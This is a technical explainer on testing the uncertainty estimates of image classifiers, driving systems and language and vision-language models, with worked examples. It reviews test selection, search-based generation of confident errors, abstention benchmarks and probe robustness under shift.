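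Selecting by uncertainty became popular because it finds errors quickly. *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (Byun, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) ranked images of handwritten digits by confidence, by uncertainty and by how unusual the network's internal response was. The rankings scored 88% to 94.8% on a measure of how early the errors appear, on which a random order scores about 50%. But the paper warned that a network can be 99% confident in a wrong answer. *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Papadakis and colleagues, 2019) found a correlation of only about 0.3 between uncertainty and misclassification on real images, so many errors could still be confident ones. The correlation rose to about 0.6 when the study added adversarial images, which are altered on purpose to fool a network.

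Hu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, measured the blind spot. They used eight selection methods, and random selection, to choose images for labelling from the test sets of ten classifiers, with a budget of 10% of each test set. They then added artificial images equal in number to the budget. In one experiment, the classifier got all the added images right with low confidence. In the other, it got them all wrong with high confidence, above 0.95 on four of the five datasets. The score was the number of errors found divided by the most that could be found within the budget.

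On average, the correct but uncertain images reduced the score by 52.49%, because the methods used their labels on images the model had classified correctly. The wrong but confident images reduced it by 39.80%. That 39.80% is probably too high, because two methods have much better starting scores in this comparison than elsewhere in the paper (0.93 instead of 0.47, and 0.76 instead of 0.25). With the lower starting scores, the average reduction is about 26%.

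Both averages also depend on how many errors a classifier made before Hu and colleagues added confident ones. On a digit classifier with 113 original errors, selecting the images with the lowest class probability scored 0.95 before the addition and 0.11 after it. On a classifier with about 2,300 original errors, the same method scored 0.79 both times, because there were still enough uncertain errors to fill the selection budget. The method found practically none of the added errors on either classifier.

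The share of added confident errors that each method found is therefore more informative. Random selection found 9%. Two methods based on class probabilities found none, and Monte Carlo dropout found 1%. These low shares were almost guaranteed, because Hu and colleagues made the images to have high confidence. It is more surprising that most methods using other information did no better than chance. *Distance-based surprise adequacy* (DSA), which compares a network's internal response to an input with its responses to the training data, also found 9%. Only TestRank did better on average, with 14%, but a single classifier on which it found 87% raised that average. It averaged 6% on the other nine.

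Correct but uncertain inputs also matter, because they cause false alarms. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Uncertainty Quantification-Based Misbehavior Predictors for Autonomous Driving Systems*, generated both kinds of difficult case for systems that use uncertainty to predict when a simulated car will misbehave. Uncertain but correct cases lowered the F₃ score by 18 points. If *P* is the share of alarms that are justified and *R* the share of failures that trigger an alarm, then

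$$F_3=\frac{10PR}{9P+R}.$$

This score weights missed failures much more heavily than false alarms, so a drop of 18 points can mean many more false alarms. For example, if *R* stays at 0.90, *P* would have to fall from 0.80 to about 0.24 to cause that drop.

### The best selection method depends on the goal

In *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 15 selection methods on images, text and Android apps. They used the original test data and data with five kinds of shift: corruption, adversarial changes, the passage of time, a different data source, and changed label frequencies. They selected 50 to 200 inputs at a time, with an average of 125. The table shows results for classifiers.

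| Method | Errors found | Error in estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DSA | 105 | 73 points |
| DeepGini (class probabilities) | 59 | 36 points |
| Random selection | 16 | 2 points |

DSA found the most errors, but it also gave the worst estimate of accuracy, because a test set made up mostly of errors understates how accurate the model is. For a third goal, choosing inputs for retraining, the best method for classifiers favours inputs that activate the network's units in many different ways. Retraining on inputs chosen by DSA slightly reduced accuracy on average. The ranking of the methods changed little from one kind of shift to another, so a team's goal matters more than the kind of shift when choosing a method.

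None of the three goals was to find confident errors. Zhang and colleagues counted every error equally, so DSA's lead doesn't conflict with its poor result on the confident errors that Hu and colleagues added.

To find confident errors in existing data, a team needs a second source of information, such as another, independently trained model. The team can run both models on the same inputs and label those on which the tested model is confident but the other disagrees. In the invented example, suppose the second model disagrees on 200 of the 8,000 confident photographs, including 50 of the 80 errors. Labeling those 200 would reveal 50 confident errors, whereas labeling 500 random photographs from the top row would reveal five. The method would miss the other 30 errors because both models make them.

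### How a search works

If the pool contains few confident errors, the tester can create some. Sicking and colleagues call for a search guided by the quality of the uncertainty estimate but don't describe an algorithm. A generic one has six steps:

1. **Choose starting inputs.** The tester takes labelled inputs that the model gets right, ideally from data not used for training and from every stratum of interest.
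2. **Define the allowed changes.** These might be limits on brightness and blur, or on the position and speed of a pedestrian in a simulator. The changes should not alter the right answer.
3. **Create and score candidates.** The software makes random changes, runs the model on the results and gives each a score, such as its negative log-likelihood (NLL).
4. **Keep the best and repeat.** The software changes the highest-scoring candidates again, and often also combines them with each other.
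5. **Check validity.** The software rejects candidates that break a rule, such as a pedestrian standing inside a wall. People later check the candidates that remain.
6. **Stop.** The search ends when it finds a confident error or uses up its budget. The tester records the failed searches too.

Hu and colleagues used this kind of search to make their artificial images. The search keeps 200 candidates and runs for at most 200 rounds, so one starting image can require up to 40,000 runs of the model.

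The following invented search starts from a photograph of a cat. Each row adds a change to the previous ones.

| Change | Probability of "animal" | NLL | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 0.03 | Right and confident |
| Slightly darker | 0.90 | 0.11 | Right, at the threshold |
| Some blur | 0.62 | 0.48 | Right but uncertain |
| Glare from a headlight | 0.20 | 1.61 | Wrong, confidence 0.80 |
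| Stronger glare | 0.04 | 3.22 | Wrong, confidence 0.96 |

NLL rises at every step, even before the first mistake, so it measures the search's progress throughout. A search for high confidence alone would never leave the first row. Hu and colleagues solve this problem by changing the objective during the search. They raise the probability of the second most likely class while the model's answer is still right, then raise its confidence in the wrong answer once it makes a mistake.

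NLL alone is not enough to identify confident errors when there are many classes. With ten classes, a model could give the true class a probability of 0.01 and each of the others 0.11. The NLL is 4.6, higher than in the last row of the table, but the model is not confident in any class. The stopping rule should therefore require high confidence in a wrong class as well as a high NLL.

ECE is a poor objective for this search because it is defined only for groups of inputs. Suppose a group contains 100 inputs, each with a confidence of 0.90, and the model gets 93 of them right. The gap is 0.03. If the search changes one of those 93 inputs so that the model gets it wrong with the same confidence, the gap falls to 0.02. A search for high ECE would therefore discard the changed input, even though it is a new confident error.

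### Pairs on either side of the failure boundary

A single failure found by search may be too strange to matter. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) presents DeepJanus, a tool that instead searches for pairs of similar inputs, one that the model handles correctly and one that it doesn't. DeepJanus collects many such pairs to map the boundary at which the model begins to fail.

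DeepJanus converts a handwritten digit into curves and moves their control points instead of altering pixels directly, so the result still looks drawn by hand. For a lane-keeping system, it changes the shape of a road in a driving simulator. It then optimises two scores. For digits, the first uses the margin *m*, the model's confidence in the right class minus its confidence in the most likely wrong one. The search minimises the product of the two margins in a pair, which is positive if the model gets both inputs right. Margins of 0.8 and 0.3 give a product of 0.24, and margins of 0.8 and 0.05 give 0.04. When one margin becomes negative, the pair straddles the boundary, and its score is set to −1 however large the margins are.

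The second score rewards pairs that differ from those already found and penalises distance between a pair's two members. Early runs without the reward for difference kept finding failures in one small part of the boundary. DeepJanus also replaces some of the worst pairs with new ones made from starting inputs that haven't yet produced a failure.

Riccio and Tonella tested a good digit classifier, with an accuracy of 99.11%, and a poor one, with 84.34%. People still recognised the original digit in 69 of 90 images that the good classifier got wrong, so most were real mistakes. In the driving task, the well-trained system failed almost only on roads that break American design guidelines, such as those with curves too tight for the car's speed. The poorly trained system also failed on many acceptable roads.

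These pairs show where accuracy fails, but the model is often uncertain about both members. If a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output, a pair very close to the boundary has margins near zero on both sides. To find confident errors, a tester could replace the margin with

$$m(x)=0.90-\max_{c\ne y}p_c(x),$$

where *y* is the right class and $p_c(x)$ is the probability the model gives to class *c*. This is positive when no wrong class exceeds the threshold of 0.90 and negative when the model makes a confident error. The pairs would then show where the system stops being safe, with a harmless outcome on one side (a right answer, or one too uncertain to act on) and a wrong action on the other.

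### Searching through a sequence of events

In driving, a failure often develops over several seconds. *Adaptive stress testing* searches for sequences of disturbances in a simulator, such as a pedestrian turning round or a camera losing a frame, that lead to a failure. It prefers sequences that are likely to occur. If $p(d_t)$ is the probability of disturbance $d_t$ at time *t*, the search looks for a failure with the highest value of

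$$\sum_t \ln p(d_t).$$

Suppose one collision requires five events with a probability of 0.1 each. Their log probabilities sum to −11.5, which corresponds to a probability of 1 in 100,000. Another collision requires one event with a probability of 0.001 and four with a probability of 0.9 each. Its sum is −7.3, or about 1 in 1,500, so the search ranks it higher even though it contains the rarest single event. Also rewarding near misses helps the search make progress before it has found a collision.

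To test an uncertainty estimate this way, the tester defines failure as a collision without a timely warning, for example one in which uncertainty did not cross the alarm threshold at least two seconds before impact. The search can then find delays in the warning that still images can't reveal. But the search's probabilities come from the tester's model of how people and sensors behave. If that model gives a very low probability to pedestrians turning round in the road, the search will avoid that scene, even though it may be common.

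Simulation also limits how thorough a search can be. DeepJanus ran for 4,000 rounds with 100 pairs of digits, but for only 100 rounds with 12 pairs of roads, where scoring each new road requires a simulated drive.

### Images from a generator

Making small changes to existing images keeps a search close to them, while an image generator can produce pictures that differ more. Besides their generator of near-OOD images, Mukhoti and colleagues trained another for covariate shift. Its training rewards altered images that look different from the originals, as measured by a network whose scores correlate well with human judgements. It also rewards agreement within an ensemble of classifiers, which is meant to keep the original label correct.

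The resulting images produced very large calibration errors. One vision transformer, a common type of image network, had an ECE of 26% on them, compared with 4% on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 11% on average over the strongest standard corruptions. Part of this increase comes from the generation method because, as Mukhoti and colleagues note, rewarding agreement also encourages images that make classifiers confident, whether they are right or wrong. The 26% figure shows that images can be found on which the model is badly calibrated, but it isn't an estimate of the calibration error to expect from a shift of that size.

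Mukhoti and colleagues' evidence that the images keep their original labels comes from a different ensemble on a smaller dataset, whose predictions broadly matched those labels. Agreement from other classifiers is weak support for a test meant to reveal classifiers' mistakes, so people should check the images as well. The near-OOD images often show patches of a known class in a jumbled order, which makes them unrecognisable. Mukhoti and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter because their images rank models in broadly the same order as standard benchmarks. The four ImageNet models they tested do keep their order, but four models, all vision transformers, are too few and too similar to settle the point.

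Testers can now also use diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step, often following a written description. The search can vary the noise or the description. A description such as "a cat on a wet road at dusk" also supplies a provisional label, "cat", but the generator may draw something that no longer looks like a cat. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) therefore compares generators by the number of misclassifications they cause, the share of those images that people judge valid, and the share of the valid ones that people judge to still show the original class.

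### How many generated failures are real?

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, had 220 people check images from five generators. They call an image valid if a person can confidently give it one of the labels in the task. A valid image can still have the wrong label if the search has turned, for example, a 5 into a 1. The table shows their results for photographs of house numbers. The last column is the product of the other two.

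| Generator | Valid | Original label still right, among valid images | Real failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore (patches and lighting) | 77% | 79% | 61% |
| DLFuzz (small pixel changes) | 96% | 50% | 48% |
| Feature Perturbations (image generator) | 81% | 46% | 37% |
| Sinvad (image generator) | 90% | 9% | 8% |
| DeepJanus (curves) | 61% | 9% | 5% |

Only about eight of every 100 failures that Sinvad reports on house numbers are real. Most of its images look like proper house numbers, so checking for realism alone would miss the false failures. The result also depends on the task. On handwritten digits, people judged all of DeepJanus's images valid and 93% of them still had the right label, but on house numbers DeepJanus produced black-and-white outlines that often changed the digit.

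Two people judged the validity of each image, and these percentages exclude the images on which they disagreed, about a quarter to a third of the house numbers. Disputed images are poor evidence of a mistake, but they can serve as ambiguous inputs in a test of uncertainty.

Wrong labels are especially damaging to a search for confident errors. Suppose the search turns a 5 into an unmistakable 1, and the model answers "1" with a confidence of 0.98. The NLL under the old label is at least 3.9, so the tester records a serious failure even though the model is right. Changing the true label can be the easiest way to get a high score, so the search may come to favor such changes. Hu and colleagues guard against this by limiting how far each pixel can change, but their limit for handwritten digits is ten times looser than for the other datasets.

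Software can do only part of the checking. Riccio and Tonella tried two programs that judge an image by how well a network trained on the same data can reconstruct it. The programs agreed with people on 78% of images overall, but on ImageNet they accepted every image, including those from Sinvad, 40% of which people judged invalid. On handwritten digits, both rejected most of DeepXplore's images because the background was no longer black, though people could read them easily. Neither program checks whether the label is still right.

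A team should show every reported failure, or at least a random sample, to several reviewers who see neither the original image nor the model's answer. The reviewers should be able to choose "none of these" and should also say whether the scene could occur in practice, because a valid image need not be realistic. If 40 of 100 randomly sampled failures pass this review, the team should report about 40% of the original number. Riccio and Tonella included an image with an obvious answer in each survey and accepted responses only from people who got it right.

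### Existence is not frequency

A verified failure proves that the model can be confidently wrong on a valid input, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Suppose a search finds a confident error from 30 of 50 starting photographs. This doesn't mean that the model makes confident errors 60% of the time, because the search's success rate depends on how long it runs. With twice as many rounds, it might succeed from 40. Byun and colleagues note that generated test data in general expose faults, but that it is unclear how likely those faults are to appear in use.

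To find out whether a failure matters, the tester can make small changes to the input that caused it. If the model mistakes the cat for a vehicle only at one exact angle of glare, the failure is probably very rare. If the model also fails on 400 of 500 slightly altered versions, the weakness covers a wider range of conditions. The tester can then collect real photographs of animals in headlight glare, chosen without looking at the model's answers, and measure how often the model is confidently wrong. Estimating how common such glare is in use requires separate data.

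A search that finds no confident errors is also hard to interpret. The model may be reliable, the search may have been too short, or the allowed changes may have excluded the ones that would cause such errors. A useful check is to run the same search on a model with a known weakness, such as a copy trained without night photographs. If the search misses that weakness, finding no errors in the original model is little evidence that the model is reliable.

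### Comparing models fairly

Inputs found by searching for one model's errors bias a comparison against that model, as ImageNet-O does against ResNet-50. Suppose a team finds 100 confident errors of model A, and model B fails on 30 of the same inputs. This shows that the two models share some weaknesses, but not that B is better. A search against B might have found 100 inputs on which B fails and A fails on only 20.

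A fairer comparison repeats the search for each model with the same allowed changes, budget and starting inputs, which both models should get right. Riccio and Tonella rerun DeepJanus for each model and compare the average distance of the failures from a simple reference input, such as a straight road or a digit in a standard font. A larger distance means that the model handles greater changes correctly before it fails. The same method would show how far an input has to change before the model is confidently wrong.

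When developers train a model on the failures that a search found, the new version may handle those inputs correctly and still fail on slightly different ones. Developers can still use the old failures to check that known faults haven't returned, but they need a new search to test the new version.

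## Choosing test inputs for language and vision-language models

A tester can check whether an image classifier was trained to recognize mushrooms by reading its list of training classes. With a language model, a tester can seldom establish that a question is out of distribution, because developers rarely publish the enormous collections of text they train on. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about vision-language models, which have no closed list of classes.

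Unlike a classifier with fixed classes, a language model can reply that it doesn't know, ask for more information or point out a mistake in the question. Researchers call this *abstention*. Many tests only count abstentions, which amounts to selective prediction at a single threshold that the tester can't change. To test an uncertainty estimate, the tester also needs a number, such as the probability the model assigns to the words in its answer, the confidence it states when asked, or the share of repeated answers that agree.

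### Five substitutes for distance

Without access to the training data, testers vary something else that should affect how well the model can answer.

| What the tester varies | Example | What the test shows |
|---|---|---|
| How well known a fact is | The founding year of a capital city's university, then of a village choir | Whether confidence falls along with accuracy |
| The date of an event | A cup final before or after the training data end | Whether confidence falls where the model can't have learned the answer |
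| Whether the thing exists | The history of an invented festival | Whether the model abstains when there is nothing to know |
| Whether the question can be answered | A drug dose per kilogram, with no weight given | Whether the model notices a fault in the question |
| The task or domain | Trivia questions, then news summaries | Whether an estimate tuned on one kind of output works on another |

The questions in the first two rows have right answers, so the tester can compare confidence with accuracy. In the third and fourth rows, as with the mushroom, any confident answer is a failure. In the fourth, this is true whatever the model has learned, because even a model that knew everything should decline to give a dose without a weight.

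### Obscure facts and invented names

Testers can order facts from well known to obscure by counting how often a name occurs in a large public collection of text. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) uses Dolma, a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). It classifies terms and names as common if they occur at least 500 times and rare if they occur at most 15 times. OLMo-7B was trained on the same version of Dolma, so the counts come from its actual training data, but for other models they are only a proxy for how often a name appeared in training. Name counts also don't measure how well known a particular fact is, since many facts about famous people are obscure.

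To build a graded series, a tester could ask one question, such as "When was it founded?", about organisations in several frequency bands. An answer key for the obscure ones is hard to compile because few reliable sources cover them. Invented names need no answer key, because any information the model gives about them is wrong.

Jung and Gonen invented more than 62,000 names. For technical terms, they replaced half the words of a real term with other words or blends, turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". For events, works and places, they joined a common pattern to a rarer phrase, as in the conference name "Methods in Intelligent Human". They then discarded every name that occurred in Dolma in any of four capitalisations.

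The phrasing of a question strongly affects how often models treat an invented thing as real. Six widely used open models did so in 16.2% of answers when asked whether the thing existed, and in 33.4% when asked what it meant. The gap was larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro on technical terms, at 2.8% and 35.0%. Testing only with the question "Does this exist?" would therefore miss much of the problem, since users usually assume that what they ask about exists.

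Jung and Gonen propose using invented names as a stand-in for rare ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, the abstention rate on invented names correlated at 0.755 with the rate on rare names, but only at 0.322 with the rate on common names. This supports using invented names to compare models. It doesn't show that a model should be equally confident about invented and rare names, because it may know the right answer about a rare disease.

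Some of the invented terms also have more meaning than intended. For example, levamisole is a real drug, so it is reasonable for a model to explain "levamisole dermatitis" as skin inflammation caused by levamisole. Someone should check a sample of the generated names and remove those with an obvious meaning.

The test also needs real names for comparison. The models that abstained most on invented names, such as Llama 3.1 8B, also tended to abstain more on common ones, so part of their success was general caution. A response can also be unreliable even when the model abstains. Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstentions by hand and found false or invented information about related things in 17% of them.

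### Events after the training data end

Dates give the tester more certainty than word counts, because a model can't have learned the result of a match played after its developers finished collecting data. Developers often publish a *cutoff date* for the training data, but it is only a rough guide. People keep writing about an event for years, so the training data contain less about the last months before the cutoff than about earlier ones. Later stages of training may also add newer text.

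A tester can find where a model's knowledge actually ends by asking the same simple question about events from each month. If the model's stated cutoff is June but its accuracy is 0.90 for events in January, 0.60 for March and 0.15 for June, the transition region begins months before the cutoff, and confidence should start to fall there too. For questions certainly beyond the training data, the tester can use events after the model's release, provided the developer hasn't updated it since. The tester also has to switch off web search and avoid results a model could guess, such as the winner of a competition that one team wins every year.

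Questions about facts that change are harder to label. A model that names a former prime minister may be giving the answer that was correct when its training data was collected. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counts such a question as unanswerable if the answer has changed since the latest training cutoff among the models tested. This rule works for those models, but a newer model may have learned the new answer, and the old label would then count its correct reply as a failure to abstain. The tester should therefore record the date of each change and label the question separately for each model.

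### False premises and missing information

Kirichenko and colleagues combined 20 datasets that contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones. The unanswerable questions include those with outdated answers, unknown answers, false premises, missing facts or unclear intentions, and those that depend on personal opinion. The researchers made some of the questions with missing facts by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems. Their main measure is *recall*, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains.

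Recall ranged from almost perfect on a set of well-known unknowns to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two models with their predecessors and found that further training for step-by-step reasoning lowered recall by 24% on average, even on mathematics. The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports something similar in reasoning models, whose internal states indicate whether a problem is solvable even when the answer doesn't mention it.

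These results come from models of 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Later work supports the finding about size. *Abstain-R1* (2026) finds that larger models and stronger reasoners are not consistently better on unanswerable questions, and Jung and Gonen found that Llama 3 70B explained 51% of invented terms as if they were real, compared with 26% for the 8B version. The evidence on reasoning is more mixed. GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, gave fewer invented explanations at medium reasoning effort than at low, although this comparison covers only the runs that finished. The strongest commercial model in PhantomBench is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer Gemini models have since overtaken, so a team using a current model has to run the questions itself.

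*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) reuses AbstentionBench with 8,220 prompts, 44.7% of them unanswerable, and points out that the benchmark has only two classes, answerable and unanswerable. A question counts as answerable if it has an answer, even if the model doesn't know it. If the model then replies "I don't know", the benchmark scores this as excessive caution, although a test of uncertainty should reward it.

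The wording of a question can also reveal that it is unanswerable. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) used SelfAware, a benchmark whose unanswerable questions are often philosophical. A simple classifier based only on which words a question contained separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.87. A model could therefore do well on the benchmark by being more cautious whenever a question sounds philosophical.

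CREPE, a set of real questions from an internet forum, largely avoids this problem. About a quarter of its questions rest on a false premise, and the words alone identified these with an AUROC of only 0.59. Wagner measured the probability that five small models gave to their own answers. This probability detected the false premises with an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.58, close to chance. Yet on questions about invented countries, the same kind of measure reached 0.90 for the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B. A team that tested only invented countries would wrongly conclude that answer probability detects unanswerable questions among those people actually ask.

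Matched pairs are a stricter test. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) uses puzzles about languages, each with examples from which a reader can work out the rules. Deleting a single example makes the puzzle unsolvable. Since the two versions are otherwise identical, the general style of the question can't explain a difference in the model's confidence between them.

### Unfamiliar or merely difficult

A model can struggle with a question even after seeing thousands like it, and an unfamiliar question can be easy to answer with the relevant page at hand.

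| | Easy once the facts are known | Difficult even with the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | The capital of France | The product of two twelve-digit numbers |
| Unfamiliar | The founding year of a village choir | A proof that uses definitions published last week |

The tester can distinguish a lack of knowledge from difficulty by adding the missing information to the prompt. If accuracy on a group of questions rises from 0.20 to 0.95, the model lacked knowledge. If it rises only to 0.30, the questions are difficult. Confidence should be low in both cases before the tester adds the information, and should rise sharply afterwards only in the first case.

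Benchmarks of very hard exam questions mainly test how models handle difficulty, and some report calibration error alongside accuracy. Some of their questions also depend on obscure facts, so the calibration score mixes the effects of difficulty and obscurity. A poor score shows that the model is overconfident on hard questions, but not whether its confidence would fall on an easy question about something it had never encountered. If a benchmark includes only questions that existing models got wrong, this selection also inflates the gap between confidence and accuracy for those models.

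Wagner's results suggest that one score can't identify both wrong answers and unanswerable questions. In the model he examined most closely, average answer confidence on a standardised scale was 0.77 for right answers, −0.23 for wrong answers to answerable questions, and −0.05 for answers to unanswerable ones. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Wagner then added a second score, which used the model's internal states to judge whether a question could be answered. With separate thresholds for the two scores, Llama-3.1-8B could keep 75% of its correct answers while staying within his limits on both kinds of error, compared with 31% for a single threshold on answer confidence. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and the unanswerable questions for this comparison came from SelfAware, where wording alone reveals a lot about whether a question can be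 answered.

### Probes in five settings of growing shift

Researchers often predict a model's errors by training a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the model's internal states as input and learns from examples of right and wrong answers. Although the language model's training data may be unknown, the tester knows exactly what data the probe was trained on and can choose test data that differs from it as much as necessary.

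Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, built a test of this kind, called ProbeDrift, and trained more than 2,000 probes. They kept the test questions fixed and changed only the 1,800 examples used to train each probe, so the difficulty of the questions can't explain a difference between settings. For question answering, the five settings use these training examples:

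1. Examples from the same dataset as the test questions.
2. Examples from nine other datasets, which cover both question answering and summarisation.
3. Examples from a single other question-answering dataset.
4. Examples from three summarisation datasets.
5. Examples from a single summarisation dataset.

For tests on summaries, the two tasks swap roles.

Stacey and colleagues score each probe by its *prediction-rejection ratio* (PRR). The tester removes answers one at a time, starting with the most uncertain, and tracks the average correctness of those that remain. The area under this curve (AUC) is then compared with two others, one from removing answers in random order and one from an ideal order that removes the worst answers first:

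$$\mathrm{PRR}=\frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{probe}}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{ideal}}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}.$$

A ratio of 1 means a perfect order, 0 means chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. For example, if the probe removes four answers in the order wrong, right, wrong, right, the average correctness with four, three, two and one answers left is 0.50, 0.67, 0.50 and 1.00, with a mean of 0.67. The ideal order gives 0.50, 0.67, 1.00 and 1.00, with a mean of 0.79, and a random order has an expected mean of 0.50. The probe's gain over the random order is 0.167 and the ideal order's gain is 0.292, so the PRR is 0.167/0.292, or about 0.57. Like AUROC, the PRR depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't reveal overconfidence.

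The table shows average results for Llama-3.1-8B on three datasets with short answers (about two words) and three with long ones (about 38 words). The probe is SAPLMA, a small neural network that takes the model's internal states as input, here from either the middle or the last layer. *Sequence probability* is the probability the language model assigned to its whole answer.

| Setting | Short: middle layer | Short: last layer | Short: sequence probability | Long: middle layer | Long: sequence probability |
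|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.32 | −0.01 |
| 2. Many other datasets | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| 3. One dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| 4. Several datasets, other task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| 5. One dataset, other task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.04 | −0.01 |

On short answers, the middle-layer probe beats sequence probability only when the probe was trained on the same dataset. Sequence probability scores 0.57 whatever the probe's training data, because it needs no training examples and the test questions and language model stay the same. This constant score makes it a useful baseline for probes, but doesn't show that it would work as well on questions unfamiliar to the language model. Testing that requires obscure facts, recent events or one of the other substitutes.

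Some choices that make little difference on familiar data also matter under shift. The middle and last layers perform fairly similarly in setting 1 but very differently in setting 4. Another method, HUQ-SATMD, combines sequence probability with distances between internal states. It scored 0.59 in setting 2, slightly above the baseline, so a team that tested only this nearest shift would have chosen it. In setting 3, it scored −0.14.

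The five settings aren't cleanly ordered by distance from the test data. The middle-layer probe does better in setting 4 than in setting 3, although setting 4 is supposedly further away. Setting 3 has only one source of training examples and setting 4 has three, so the variety of training data may matter more than the task. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their settings mix differences in task, domain, difficulty and answer length. Chance also contributes, since the main results use one random seed. On a reduced version of the test, the middle-layer probe's PRR in setting 4 was 0.30 with that seed but averaged 0.22 over five seeds.

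On long answers, nearly every method fails outside the probe's own dataset. Sequence probability is no better than chance, even though it faces no distribution shift. It gives longer answers lower scores: 20 words with a probability of 0.9 each give a total of 0.12, while 37 such words give 0.02. But length can't be the whole explanation, because perplexity, which averages over the words instead of multiplying their probabilities, scored only 0.03. A long answer also contains many choices of wording that are unrelated to whether its facts are right.

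The results for long answers depend heavily on how the tester measures correctness. Stacey and colleagues mainly used AlignScore, a program that estimates whether an answer agrees with a reference, but they repeated some tests with a language model, GPT-5, as the grader. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, a probe trained on GPT-5's grades had an in-distribution PRR of 0.69 when those grades defined correctness and −0.08 when AlignScore did, with everything else unchanged.

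AlignScore gave low marks to answers that said only "yes" or "no", so it may partly measure how much the model elaborates. The comparison of graders with human judgement used 50 pairs of answers from each of three datasets, not including PubMedQA, and one of the researchers judged them all. Only one of the three datasets has long answers, and both graders agreed less well with the human judgements on it than on the other two. A long-answer result is therefore weak evidence about the probe if it reverses when the grader changes.

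### Objects that a vision-language model overlooks

For vision-language models, Lin and colleagues looked for common objects in unusual circumstances rather than unseen categories. The object may have little to do with the main scene or look different from its usual form. They took images from two collections of everyday photographs and two of street scenes, and used two image-text models, CLIP and BLIP-2, to score how well each image matched the name of an object in it. A model flagged a pair if the pair's score was very low or if another name matched the image better. Pairs flagged by both models formed a harder group than pairs flagged by only one. People then checked samples.

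The resulting benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions about both whether an image contains the object and whether it does *not*, so a model gains no advantage by always answering "yes". Random guessing is correct 50% of the time.

| Model | Ordinary pairs | Flagged by one model | Flagged by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.95% | 73.37% | 65.13% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 92.73% | 68.65% | 66.26% |
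| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.66% | 72.37% | 58.49% |

Asking the models to reason step by step didn't reliably improve accuracy. It raised Gemini's accuracy on the hardest group from 63.5% to 73.5% but lowered GPT-4o's on ordinary pairs from 92% to 78%.

Some of the tested models use CLIP to encode images, so selecting images with CLIP could bias the test against them, as ImageNet-O is biased against ResNet-50. Lin and colleagues checked this on everyday photographs by replacing first CLIP and then both scoring models. When they replaced CLIP, the accuracy of Qwen2-VL, which has a CLIP encoder, rose by 1.1 points, the largest change among the four models they tried. When they replaced both, no model's accuracy changed by more than 2.2 points. Any such bias therefore seems small.

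It is less certain that the images are out-of-distribution. Lin and colleagues argue that very few of the selected image-text pairs match the training data of open models, and that accuracy drops similarly for closed ones. But a half-hidden cup at the edge of a kitchen photograph is hard to see, even for a model trained on many images of cups. Difficult images can lower accuracy even when they are familiar, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show that the images are unfamiliar. OODBench is therefore better evidence about inputs near the edge of a model's competence than about novel ones.

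The benchmark reports accuracy and related measures but not confidence, so a tester would have to add that. The paired questions then make it easy to check whether a model's probabilities are consistent. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.90 when asked whether a bicycle is present and 0.70 when asked whether no bicycle is present, the two probabilities add up to 1.60 when they should add up to 1, so at least one is wrong.

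Other benchmarks test whether a model can tell if a question is answerable from the picture. *Dr. No* (2026) uses two of them. UNK-VQA changes a noun, an attribute or the scene so that the question and the image no longer match. MM-UPD pairs an ordinary multiple-choice question with an unsolvable version, for example one whose correct option is missing. Its *dual accuracy* counts a pair only if the model answers the ordinary version correctly and abstains on the unsolvable one, so a model that always abstains scores zero.

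### Medical questions with a decisive fact removed

A doctor who asks a model which antibiotic to prescribe may forget to mention that the patient is allergic to penicillin. A fluent, confident answer given without checking for allergies could be dangerous. Testers can imitate this omission by taking a medical exam question and deleting the sentence the answer depends on.

*Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) removes information in this way and measures uncertainty with *prediction sets*, which contain every answer option that scores above a threshold. The threshold is set using earlier questions, so that the set contains the right answer for, say, 90% of them. A set with one option indicates high confidence, and a set with all the options indicates that the model couldn't rule any out. Accuracy was lower when the sets were larger, as it should be. The model rarely abstained without reason, but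 it often failed to abstain when the missing information made abstention necessary. The 90% rate holds only for questions like those used to set the threshold, so a tester can't assume it still holds after deleting facts.

Human reviewers gave the deleted information a median importance of 3 ("essential") on a scale of 1 to 3, but considered abstention appropriate in only 77.55% of the cases they labelled. In the others, the remaining facts were apparently enough to justify an answer. A tester who labelled every shortened question as unanswerable would count some good answers as confident errors. Clinicians should review each deletion before the test, without seeing the model's response.

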